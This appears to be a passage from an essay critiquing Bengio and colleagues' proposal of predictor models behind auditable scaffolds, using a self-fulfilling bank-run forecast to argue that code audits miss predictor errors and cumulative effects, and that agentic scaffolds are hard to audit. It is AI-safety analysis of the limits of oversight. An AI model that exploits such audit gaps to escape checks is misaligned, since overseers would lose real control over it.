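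Visible code is less reassuring when the scaffold can choose among more answers. If depositors believe every forecast completely, any number from 0% to 100% satisfies the equation, so the code controls the outcome. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even if each answer passes the guardrail, many answers together could have a larger effect, so designers must check or assume that the whole series is safe.

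Auditing the code also doesn't reveal whether the predictor's estimates are right. Suppose a high forecast causes panic, but the predictor wrongly predicts that it would prompt regulators to rescue the bank. The scaffold would find no self-consistent answer and release 50%, with a predicted 10% chance of a run, when the true chance would be 90%. The auditor would find nothing wrong with the code, and the predictor could have made the mistake without any hidden goal.

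Bengio and colleagues' theorems do not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds. An auditor could easily check scaffold code that chooses between two forecasts, but code that planned a year of central bank announcements would be much harder to check, because each announcement could change how people responded to the next.
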